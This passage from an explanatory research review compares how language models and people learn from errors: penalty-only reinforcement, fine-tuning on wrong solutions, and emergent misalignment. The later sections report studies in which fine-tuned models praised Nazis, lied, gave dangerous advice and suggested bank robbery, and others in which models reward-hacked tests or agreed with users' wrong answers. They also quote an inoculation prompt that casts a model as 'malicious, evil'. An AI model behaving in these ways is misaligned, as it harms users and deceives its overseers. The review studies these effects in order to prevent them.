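Raising z_w by a small amount raises this quantity by 1 − p_w times that amount. Raising any other score z_v lowers it by p_v times that amount. A training step that penalises w therefore changes the scores as follows, where η is the step size:

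- The score of the penalised answer falls by η × (1 − p_w).
- The score of every other answer v rises by η × p_v.

Answers that were already likely get the biggest increases. The table shows what one penalty, with η set to 1, does to two models that give the same wrong answer half the time.

| Model and answer | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model: penalised answer | 50% | −0.50 | 30% |
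| Stronger model: right answer | 40% | +0.40 | 59% |
| Stronger model: another wrong answer | 10% | +0.10 | 11% |
| Weaker model: penalised answer | 50% | −0.50 | 37% |
| Weaker model: right answer | 5% | +0.05 | 6% |
| Weaker model: nine other wrong answers | 5% each | +0.05 each | 6% each |

The penalty raises the stronger model's chance of answering correctly by 19 percentage points and the weaker model's by only about one. In the weaker model, most of the probability that the penalty removes from one wrong answer goes to other wrong answers. If the model had a single alternative wrong answer at 45% instead of nine at 5% each, that answer would rise to 66% and the right one would fall very slightly. Training would then start to penalise that wrong answer too, so the model could still improve, but slowly.

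Rewarding a right answer changes the scores in the opposite way. A reward of the same size would raise the probability of the right answer from 40% to 65% in the stronger model and from 5% to 15% in the weaker one. So a penalty is nearly as useful as a reward for the stronger model and much less useful for the weaker one. But the weaker model produces a right answer only one time in twenty, so it can rarely be rewarded.

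This calculation treats the scores as independent, but in a real model the same parameters produce all of them. Razin and colleagues showed experimentally that lowering one answer's score can also lower the score of a similar answer.

### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tried this on real models. They had Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, write eight solutions to each of 7,500 problems, then checked the final answers automatically. They trained one copy of the model only on its right solutions, rewarding each, and another only on its wrong solutions, penalising each. They trained two more copies on both, using the standard methods PPO and GRPO.

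The researchers then measured how often each model solved a problem in one try, and how often at least one of many tries succeeded. The second measure shows whether a model can still find solutions it rarely gives. For example, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on MATH and AIME 2025, a harder competition.

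| Training | MATH, one try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, one try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |

Training only by penalizing wrong solutions did almost as well on one try at MATH as training on both right and wrong solutions, and it didn't reduce the range of problems the model could solve in 256 tries. Training only on right solutions reduced that range. The AIME results show the same pattern but are less reliable, because the competition has only 30 problems and the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

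Penalties alone can work because a model's chances of being right and being wrong add up to one, so lowering the total probability of wrong answers raises the total probability of right ones. If training could account for every possible answer, penalising wrong answers and rewarding right ones would change the model in exactly the same way. In practice, training uses only a few sampled answers. Rewarding the right answers in that sample makes them more likely to come up again and other right answers less likely. Penalising the wrong answers preserves more of the variety among right answers.

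The penalty falls on every token in a wrong solution, including those in correct steps, but this does less damage than it could. Zhu and colleagues lower the token's probability instead of its log-probability, which multiplies both changes in the list above by p_w. The push on the penalised token still shrinks towards zero as the model becomes certain of it, so penalties barely affect ordinary grammar, for example. The penalties for a problem also stop once the model no longer gets it wrong. Performance still declined when the researchers continued training for hundreds of steps. Adding rewards at a tenth of their usual weight avoided the decline, and the model solved 76.6% of MATH problems in one try and 96.7% when given 256 tries.

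A second model, Qwen3-4B, solves 94.5% of MATH problems in one try when it uses its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before answering. Zhu and colleagues trained it with this mode turned off. Penalties alone brought it to 94.0%, about the same as in thinking mode, whereas rewards alone didn't improve it. The model clearly had the ability already, and penalising its wrong answers seems to have been enough to bring it out. Hamdan and Yuret similarly argue that wrong answers in training help a model to use knowledge it already has.

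Wang and colleagues found that a model's existing probabilities can guide penalty-only training for more than one step. They trained small Llama models to forget certain information by penalising answers that contained it. The training data contained no preferred answers, but throughout training the penalties moved the models towards the answers they would eventually give, which need not be good ones.

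### What happens when the model is weak at the task?

Both of Zhu's models were good at mathematics before the training. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested whether penalties also work when a model starts out poor at the task. They used Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and logic puzzles, and measured each model's skill beforehand by the share of problems it solved at least once in several tries. Qwen was good at mathematics and Llama was not. Both were good at two kinds of puzzle and poor at the rest.

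Training on penalties alone helped on tasks a model was already good at. On other tasks, it brought no noticeable gain, and training on right answers alone did better. The weak models could learn these tasks, since standard training on both right and wrong answers raised Qwen's score on one set of logic puzzles from 1.5% to 42.6%, and Llama's from 0.8% to 21.0%.

This is the most direct test of prior skill in models, and its result agrees with the calculation above. It is better evidence than a comparison between two models would be, because the same model benefited on some tasks and not on others. But both models were similar in size, and the tasks differed in other ways besides how well the models could do them.

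A model could also seem skilled because it has memorised the test. When Wu and colleagues gave Qwen the first 60% of each problem in a MATH test set, it completed 21% of the problems word for word, compared with 4% for Llama. Qwen had probably seen some of the test during pretraining. But memorisation can't fully explain the models' performance, because they showed no sign of having memorised the puzzles they were good at.

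More seriously, almost any training seems to help a model on a task it is good at. Training raised Qwen's score on the MATH test from 40.8% to 55.3% when it rewarded only correct formatting, to 57.5% when rewards were random, and to 71.0% when it rewarded correct answers. Some of the gains that Zhu and colleagues attribute to penalties might therefore have little to do with which answers were wrong. They could have checked this by penalising answers at random.

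Other results are consistent with the pattern but don't test it. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training with penalties alone matched standard training on familiar kinds of problems, but the model already scored 82% on one of the tests before training. Di and colleagues point out that putting wrong answers in the prompt helps weak models less, because the benefit also depends on how well a model can reason and follow instructions.

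### Finding the step that went wrong

A year before Zhu's experiments, researchers had more trouble getting models to benefit from their own wrong solutions. In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models on problems and solutions written by GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They then had the models attempt the problems, and used DPO to train them to prefer right solutions over wrong ones. This did no better than fine-tuning on correct solutions alone.

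One likely reason is that a wrong solution can contain many good steps. In one problem they discuss, Betty wants a $100 wallet and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents give her twice as much. A model might correctly work out that she has $50, but then write that her grandparents give her 15 + 2 = 17 dollars and conclude that she still needs $18 instead of $5. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of the whole solution, including the correct first step.

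Setlur and colleagues located the bad step by having the model continue from each point in the solution several times. The value of a step is the change in the chance of success:

A(step) = (chance of a right answer after the step) − (chance of a right answer before it)

If the model reaches $5 in eight of ten attempts after the first step and in none after the second, the second step has a value of −0.8. The researchers then used DPO to reject the solution only up to the step where the chance of success was lowest. Models trained this way did as well as if they had been fine-tuned on about eight times as many problems with correct solutions.

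The eightfold saving in data represents a modest improvement, because extra data reduced errors only slowly in these experiments. Going by the published trends, eight times as much data would cut the error rate by about a quarter on GSM8K and a tenth on MATH.

This method also depends on what the model can already do. If the model almost never reaches the right answer from any point in a solution, every step looks equally bad, and the procedure can't identify where the solution went wrong. Zhu and colleagues later got good results without locating the bad steps. Part of the reason may be that their models kept producing new solutions during training, while Setlur's pairs were fixed in advance.

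### Is a model's probability like a pupil's expertise?

A penalty indicates only that an answer was wrong, like a teacher's cross with no explanation. A pupil who was torn between 0.25 and 0.7 can then choose 0.7, but one who doesn't understand decimals may apply another misconception. Whether the learner is a model or a pupil, it must already have a right answer as an alternative.

The resemblance is weaker in detecting errors. Much of the case against showing errors to beginners is that they can't tell what is wrong. In the experiments by Zhu and Wu, a program checked the answers, so the models never had to notice a mistake. A weak model has no good alternative, which corresponds only to the beginner's difficulty in repairing an error.

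People can also get that alternative from an explanation. A pupil who doesn't know about tenths and hundredths can read about them on Maya's page, but couldn't learn about them from a penalty alone. This suggests that developers should give a weak model right answers or corrections as well as penalties. Explained mistakes may not be enough, though, since the smallest of An and colleagues' models gained no more from them than from the corrected solutions alone.

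For models, the calculation also predicts that penalties help most at an intermediate level of skill. A model that is right with probability p gives a wrong answer with probability 1 − p, and each penalty raises the right answer's score in proportion to p. The average increase is therefore proportional to p × (1 − p). This product is 0.25 when the model is right half the time, and about 0.05 when it is right 5% or 95% of the time. Something similar may be true of people, since an expert has little left to correct. Most of the classroom studies can't show this because they compare only weaker pupils with stronger ones.

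A model can count as knowing something that we wouldn't say a pupil knows. Wu and colleagues treat a model as skilled if it often finds a right answer within several tries, even if most of the tries fail. Training can build on those rare successes because the model can make thousands of attempts and a program can mark every one. This would be impractical with a pupil who solves a problem once in a hundred attempts.

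## Do errors help most on unfamiliar problems?

People gain most from error management training when the test tasks are unlike the ones they practised, with an average advantage of 0.80 standard deviations, compared with 0.20 on familiar tasks. One experiment with language models found a pattern that is probably only superficially similar. Models that imitated wrong solutions to mathematics problems did about as well on mathematics as models that imitated right ones, and much better on other subjects. But most of the "wrong" solutions may have been right, and answering questions on another subject isn't the same as adapting a procedure.

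### Imitating wrong solutions

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) had the model Qwen3-8B solve mathematics problems and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics. A program sorted the solutions by whether the final answer matched the recorded one. The researchers then fine-tuned five other models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, on solutions with right answers, solutions with wrong answers, or both. The training text did not mark which solutions were wrong. Unlike penalty-only training, fine-tuning on wrong solutions makes them more probable.

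Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.5% on four mathematics tests whether it had been trained to imitate right or wrong answers to mathematics problems. On MMLU, it scored 55.8% before fine-tuning, 61.0% after training on right answers, and 73.1% after training on wrong ones. Training on both gave 72.2%, only slightly less than training on wrong answers alone.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much better wrong answers worked than right ones. A minus sign means right answers worked better. The general tests are MMLU, a harder version called MMLU-Pro, and a set of reasoning puzzles.

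| Model | Trained on mathematics, tested on mathematics | Trained on mathematics, general tests | Trained on MMLU, general tests | Trained on MMLU, tested on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −1.4 | +10.9 | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | +14.8 | −2.8 | +3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −4.5 | +10.0 | −4.2 | −1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +2.1 | +9.9 | −5.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.8 | +14.3 | +2.3 | +4.3 |

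The out-of-domain advantage is large and consistent after training on mathematics, but after training on MMLU it disappears in the two largest models. In the 3B and 7B models, it depends mostly on one test of 40 problems, where training on wrong answers led to four more correct solutions. Without that test, the advantage shrinks to 0.6 and 1.5 points.

Some of the gaps may also have little to do with reasoning. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.5% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. The model must usually have failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. Some training sets may have fixed this problem more than others.

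### Why wrong solutions might help elsewhere

Tian and colleagues suggest that wrong solutions are more varied than correct ones because there are more ways to get a problem wrong than right. A model trained on many kinds of error may learn the features of reasoning that they share, instead of shortcuts that only work in mathematics. The training loss also fell more slowly on wrong solutions, which the researchers interpret as a sign that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

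The third part of their explanation is that the models' output became more varied. They measured this with entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens:

H = − Σᵥ pᵥ log pᵥ

Here pᵥ is the probability of token v. If a model gives "0.7" a probability of 0.9 and "0.25" a probability of 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If it gives each 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. While reasoning, the model trained on wrong mathematics answers had about a third more entropy than the one trained on right answers. It also wrote words such as "maybe" and "wait" more often. Tian and colleagues think it explored more approaches before choosing an answer.

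### Were the wrong answers wrong?

The first part of this explanation depends on the wrong solutions containing a variety of errors. Tian and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to classify the errors, and it put 2,599 of the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions in a category called "Evaluation System". Gemini's instructions list two problems under this heading: the recorded answer is incorrect, or the checking program failed to recognise a correct answer. For example, a program might reject "1/2" because the recorded answer is "0.5".

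Neither of these is a reasoning error. If the classification is accurate, 71% of the supposedly wrong solutions were right. Gemini may have accepted plausible solutions too readily, but reasoning errors would make up half of the set only if it misclassified almost a third of that 71%.

For MMLU, only 23% of the wrong solutions fell into this category. So the training set with a much larger share of real errors improved out-of-domain performance less. We'd expect the opposite if the errors were responsible for the improvement, although the two sets also differ in subject and size.

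A fairly cheap experiment would help settle this. The researchers could train one copy of a model on some of the 2,599 "Evaluation System" solutions and another on an equal number of solutions with real errors. If the first copy did as well on MMLU as the second, reasoning errors would not be needed to explain the benefit.

### Wrong answers come from harder questions

Even with real errors, it is hard to compare training on right and wrong solutions, because a model makes more errors on hard questions. Tian and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong solutions but don't mention matching them by question, so the models trained on wrong solutions may have seen harder or more varied problems. In Pan and colleagues' experiments on corrected errors, choosing harder problems made a bigger difference than including errors.

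Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar pattern with another model, Olmo3-7B, and suggest harder problems as a possible explanation. After training for 16 passes on 400 mathematics solutions, the model scored 29.3% on the science test GPQA if the solutions had wrong answers and 23.4% if they had right ones. The scores were closer on two mathematics competitions. On one, the model scored 40.0% after training on wrong answers and 37.3% after training on right ones, and on the other it scored 33.3% and 34.2%.

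The difference on GPQA might reflect how often the models finished their reasoning rather than how much science they got right, so it may not be independent support for a special benefit on unfamiliar subjects. After a single pass through 6,400 solutions, the models scored below 5%, while guessing would score 25%. Kopiczko and colleagues point out that a model that doesn't finish its reasoning can't give an answer, and that more repetition made models finish more often.

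*Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) came closer to separating the effect of errors from the effect of difficulty. The researchers had a 27-billion-parameter model write 64 solutions to each problem, then chose one right and one wrong solution for each problem that had both. On MATH, a two-billion-parameter model scored 23% after training on the right solutions and 19% after training on the wrong ones. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, three models scored between 34% and 38% after training on right solutions and between 16% and 21% after training on wrong ones.

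Wrong solutions did one or two points better than right ones on GSM8K's school word problems. But the researchers seem to have chosen the right solutions for that comparison at random, without matching them by question. Wrong solutions had no advantage where the matching was better, as we'd expect if the advantage came from the questions. These experiments tested models only on the kind of problem they had trained on, so they can't rule out a benefit on unfamiliar subjects.

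### What a wrong solution can still teach

A solution with a wrong answer often contains much sound reasoning. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a graph shows how far Sam drove between 6 and 11 a.m. The solution takes each gridline as 40 miles instead of 20, and concludes that Sam averaged 64 miles per hour instead of 32. But it counts the hours correctly, checks the total against the distances for each hour, and divides distance by time, so a model that imitates it mostly practises good reasoning.

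Li, Cao and colleagues (*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, 2025) tested which parts of a solution matter. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 4,600 long solutions, after altering either the content of the steps or how they fitted together. The table shows the average score on four mathematics tests.

| Training solutions | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 56.7% |
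| Right solutions, unaltered | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| Half of the digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of the digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted, leaving only the final write-up | 49.5% |
| Steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

The model still improved when most of the digits were nonsense, but not when the steps were in a random order. It seems to have learned how to organise a long solution, including when to check a result or try another approach. It could probably already do most of the arithmetic. The last two rows of the table support this, since the final write-ups were intact and the borrowed steps came from correct solutions.

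These results help explain why wrong answers do so little damage, but not why they would be better than right ones. In this experiment, wrong answers were 3.2 points worse. Most of that gap comes from three problems on one small test, so the two kinds of solution may have been about equally useful.

Chandra and colleagues also asked a model to write completely flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas. The two-billion-parameter model scored 23% on MATH after training on right solutions, 18% when a quarter of the solutions were completely flawed, and 8% when all of them were. These results suggest that exposure to varied errors is not valuable in itself.

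### Slow fitting and branching without errors

A model can also be slow to fit solutions that all have correct answers. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, Li, Xi and colleagues (2026) had DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems and kept only the correct solutions. They then trained four other models on each model's solutions separately. The loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 on R1's solutions but only to about 0.6 on those from gpt-oss. Yet all four models scored higher after training on the gpt-oss solutions than on R1's, by about 5 points for the three Qwen models and 21 for Llama-3.1-8B.

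This fits Tian and colleagues' idea that text can be useful even though a model fits it slowly, but it shows that the text doesn't need to contain wrong answers. Their own training method, called GLOW, also ignores whether an answer is right. It gives each solution a weight:

w = α × (1 − σ(β × Δ))

Here Δ is how much the solution's loss has fallen since the previous pass through the data, σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and α and β are constants. With α at 1 and β at 12, a solution whose loss hasn't changed has a weight of 0.5, and one whose loss fell by 0.1 has a weight of 0.23. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on right and wrong mathematics solutions together, GLOW raised its average on the general tests from 65.6% to 67.3%. GLOW also raised its average on the mathematics tests from 52.7% to 55.2%, so the benefit was not specific to unfamiliar subjects.

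The branching study gives less support to the idea that exploration helps. R1 proposed a new approach in 33% of its steps, compared with 23% for gpt-oss, and often moved on without working the idea out. Models trained on R1's solutions did the same. When Li, Xi and colleagues removed from the training data the 20% of R1's solutions with the highest share of steps containing words like "Perhaps" and "Alternatively", Qwen3-8B's average on five mathematics tests rose from 57.4% to 59.4%. Removing the longest 20% instead lowered the average to 54.5%, so the improvement didn't come from shorter solutions.

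These branching words resemble the "maybe" and "wait" that became more common after Tian's training on wrong answers. The branching study tested only mathematics, so branching may waste effort on familiar problems but help on unfamiliar ones. But the higher entropy may also be a side effect of training on harder questions. One test would be to make the model trained on right answers choose its tokens more randomly. If its MMLU score didn't improve, more varied output alone would be an unlikely explanation.

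### Right answers can transfer too

Models trained only on right answers to mathematics problems can improve elsewhere too, although Tian's result might suggest that they would do badly. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics solutions, all with verified answers. Its score on MMLU-Pro rose from 61.8% to 74.4%, and its score on a programming test rose from 37.5% to 55.1%.

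The MMLU-Pro score first fell to about 41%, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the training was harmful. Stopping early probably doesn't explain Tian's result, because Tian's models trained for roughly as many steps as Ren's, and Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score after training on right answers stayed between 61% and 64% from the fifth pass to the twentieth. The two experiments used different models and questions, and Tian discarded any solution over 8,192 tokens, half of Ren's limit, which may have left few hard problems among Tian's right answers.

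Ren and colleagues also removed the model's exploratory thinking from the training solutions and kept only the final write-ups. The thinking contains false starts, checks and corrections, so it resembles error management training more than unmarked wrong answers do. Including it raised scores by an average of 31 points on two mathematics tests and 12 points on three tests of programming, science and general knowledge. The thinking therefore helped on unfamiliar subjects, but it helped more on mathematics, the familiar one, which is the opposite of the pattern in people.

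### Is another subject an unfamiliar task?

A task tests adaptive transfer if it requires a new procedure, whereas a test is out-of-domain for a model if it covers a different subject from the training data. A pupil may have to adapt a procedure within the same subject, for example to find a number between 0.7 and 0.71. A medical question is out-of-domain after mathematics training, but a model may be able to answer it by recalling a fact from pretraining.

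The training also differs. People in error management training work through their own errors, whereas Tian's models imitated another model's unmarked solutions. Most of the mathematics solutions may have contained no errors. The current evidence therefore gives little reason to think that the two benefits have the same cause or that one would predict the other.

A better experiment would vary the subject and the procedure separately. The artificial problems that Ye and colleagues used would suit this because a program can check every step. In the earlier example, a model learns to work out the number of black pens from the numbers of red and blue ones. A familiar test would change only the numbers. An adaptive test would ask for the number of red pens given 14 black ones and 4 blue ones, so the model would have to work backwards. Two more tests would set the same tasks in another subject,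 such as chemistry.

For each training problem, the researchers would need a correct solution and one with a confirmed reasoning error, both from the same model and of similar length. One copy of a model would train on the correct solutions, a second on the incorrect ones, and a third on the incorrect ones followed by corrections. All three would train on the same number of tokens, and the researchers would repeat the training several times to measure chance variation.

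If, in both subjects, either kind of training on errors had its biggest advantage when the model had to work backwards, the resemblance to adaptive transfer would be real. If the advantage depended only on the subject, the effect in models would be different from the one in people. If the advantage disappeared once the problems were the same, the choice of questions would be the most likely explanation of Tian's result.

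## When do examples of bad conduct make a model behave badly?

Examples of bad conduct are most likely to make a model behave badly in general when they dominate its fine-tuning data and nothing in the data suggests an innocent reason for them. Asking for the bad behaviour in the training prompts prevents much of this general misbehaviour. But a model trained on such prompts, or on bad examples mixed with good ones, may still misbehave when a question resembles the training data.

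### Insecure code and unrelated questions

In the previous section, models that imitated unmarked wrong solutions stayed about as good at mathematics and sometimes improved at other subjects, but those experiments measured only whether answers were correct. To study conduct, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with code that contained security flaws. The users in these examples never asked for flaws, and the assistant never mentioned them.

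The researchers then asked questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" About 20% of the answers were misaligned. For example, the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment, because the bad behaviour was far broader than the training. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble coding tasks, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 65% (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*).

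They also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure code in response to the same requests. The other had the same insecure code, but the user asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment on the standard questions, so the flawed code alone was not enough to cause it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect and found it with training data on other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance, mathematics and other topics. All of these datasets caused more misalignment than insecure code did. When a user needed money quickly, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers were slightly more harmful than obviously wrong ones. Tian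 and colleagues' wrong mathematics solutions, by contrast, were a model's failed attempts at the right answer. That might make them safer to imitate, but models trained on them would have to be tested for misalignment to find out.

Not every model reacts this way. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Stopping the training early usually avoided it and kept over 90% of the improvement on the task. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), training on insecure code made all four models tested, all of them large, less aligned. But size isn't the only factor. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time after training on bad advice.

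The rates also depend on how researchers measure them. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that most studies reuse a small set of questions, and that results change with the choice of judge and cut-off. Small rates are especially hard to interpret. *Position* (2026) describes a model that gave misaligned answers 5.9% of the time after training on odd but harmless tastes in art and music. An earlier study had found 4.0% after training on insecure code. A rate of 4% or 5% may therefore show only that fine-tuning on unusual text disrupts a model, though this explanation is less plausible for GPT-4o's 20%.

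### What a stated reason changes

Wang and colleagues explain emergent misalignment in terms of personas. In pretraining, a model learns to continue text by many kinds of speakers, including malicious ones. If it is then trained to write insecure code for users who didn't ask for it, one way to make that code more probable is to write more like a malicious speaker, who would also give bad advice and lie.

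To test this, the researchers compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after the training. One pattern that became stronger was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Artificially strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models improved their answers. This is good evidence that the pattern helps cause the behaviour, although several other patterns, many of them related to sarcasm, had similar effects.

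A simple calculation shows why a legitimate reason might matter. Imagine a reader trying to work out from the training examples whether the assistant is malicious. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

odds of malice after the example = odds before × P(this code | malicious) / P(this code | helpful)

Suppose the odds that an assistant is malicious start at 1 to 999. A malicious assistant slips a flaw into somebody's code half the time, and a helpful one does so by accident 1% of the time. One flawed example multiplies the odds by 50, which raises the probability of malice from 0.1% to about 5%. A second raises it to 71%. But if the user has asked for flawed code to show to a class, both kinds of assistant would supply it equally often, perhaps 90% of the time. Because the rates are equal, the probability stays at 0.1% however many examples the reader sees.

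Although fine-tuning doesn't calculate these odds, it tends to produce internal changes that make the answers in the training data more probable. A malicious persona makes those answers more probable only if a helpful assistant would have answered differently.

The stated reason didn't make the training harmless. In a follow-up, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same educational data. The model was almost never misaligned on the standard questions, but when they added phrases such as "I'm preparing materials for my class", 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from a model trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed hardly any such effect.

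### How much bad data does it take?

Most developers have some bad examples in their data, so they need to know how many are too many. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with between 10% and 90% of the examples wrong. In finance, health and law, some sets had obvious errors and others had subtle ones. They trained three models for each of the 35 combinations.

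Each model answered 100 new questions about the subject it had been trained on, and a separate set of questions about unrelated subjects. Another model judged the answers. The table shows the results for obvious errors. The 0% row is GPT-4o without fine-tuning.

| Wrong examples in training | Code: poor or dangerous answers | Finance | Health | Law | Harmful answers to unrelated questions, after finance | After law |
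|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 | 9.5% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 | 22.5% | 29.7% |

Ouyang and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on data that was 10% to 25% wrong left poor and dangerous answers about as rare as before. These answers rose sharply when at least three-quarters of the examples were wrong. The results don't support the paper's conclusion that performance and safety can deteriorate tenfold once 10% to 25% of the data is wrong, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers call the effects of that much wrong data insignificant.

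The number of excellent answers did fall after fine-tuning. The judge rated 78 of 100 answers about law as excellent before fine-tuning, but only 9 after fine-tuning with 10% wrong examples, when it rated most of the others as good. The number was also low with 50% wrong examples, at 6, so the errors probably weren't the main cause. Something common to all the training sets, such as a plainer style of answer, would explain the drop better. Ouyang and colleagues could have settled this by fine-tuning a model only on correct examples, but they didn't.

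The study has other weaknesses. The published health table for unrelated questions repeats the finance figures, so it gives no usable results for health. Models trained on code gave no harmful answers to unrelated questions even when 90% of the code was bad, which may mean the test was too easy to pass.

Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice was subtly wrong, but only at 75% for code. The pattern they had linked to morally questionable characters became more active with as little as 5% bad data, before any misalignment showed up in the answers. Both studies suggest that a few bad examples rarely cause visible misalignment, but they found different thresholds, so a developer can't rely on either one.

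### Misbehaviour that depends on the prompt

A model that seems fine on standard questions may still misbehave on other prompts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary, helpful chat. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they added to the same questions an instruction to write the answer inside a Python template, 22.3% of answers were misaligned for the model trained on 20% insecure code, and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%.

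The loss explains this, just as it explains why labels work in conditional training. All the chat answers were good and all the code was bad, so the model could predict from the look of the prompt which kind of answer came next. Ouyang's and Wang's mixtures had good and bad answers about the same subject, so their prompts were less useful for predicting which kind would follow.

The cue can be a subject as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered the standard questions harmlessly, but when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

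Retraining on good examples can also leave some misalignment behind. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment on their questions. After 10,000 examples of helpful chat, Dubiński's GPT-4o also looked normal on the standard questions, but it was about ten times as likely to give a misaligned answer in the Python template. The rate there was still only 0.4%, so retraining had removed most of the misalignment. Mixing other examples in with the bad ones can work less well. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that adding unrelated chat to bad advice on finance, medicine and sport reduced misalignment only slightly, if at all.

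### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

Inoculation prompting is a training method that applies the lesson of the educational dataset. The developer leaves the bad examples unchanged but adds a request for the bad behaviour to each training prompt, then omits that request when people use the model. Two groups published the idea in the same month.

The simplest demonstration involves no misconduct. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on answers to mathematics problems, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. One copy was trained with the instruction "You always respond in Spanish." When it was then tested with only the instruction "Be concise", it answered in English capitals 75% of the time. A second copy, trained with an instruction to use capitals, answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. Each copy mostly learned the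 habit that its training instruction did not mention. With a different neutral instruction at test time, the first copy answered in English capitals only 35% of the time.

Tan and colleagues then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code data. This almost completely prevented emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1. The same sentence also worked for two other datasets, one of which contained unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos.

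In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) wanted models to learn something useful from flawed examples. They trained Qwen-2-7B on programming solutions that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed on other inputs. This is a form of reward hacking, or exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. Adding a request for this kind of cheating to the training prompts made the model cheat less and solve more problems. Although every training example was a cheat, the model was better after training than before with two of the four requests they tried.

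They had similar success with three other faults: agreeing with users' wrong answers, writing abusive replies, and judging restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned the ambiance. When they added such requests to data without the fault, the models learned about as well as usual, though in one setting they became worse at following instructions.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during reinforcement learning, and found that inoculation reduced the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) reports that Anthropic later used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

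### When inoculation fails

The wording of the request can make a surprising difference. To stop models from agreeing with wrong answers, Wichers and colleagues trained them with the request "Behave as if the above solution is correct." The training worked much less well when they replaced "Behave" with "Respond". A developer also has to know what the bad behaviour is before writing a request for it.

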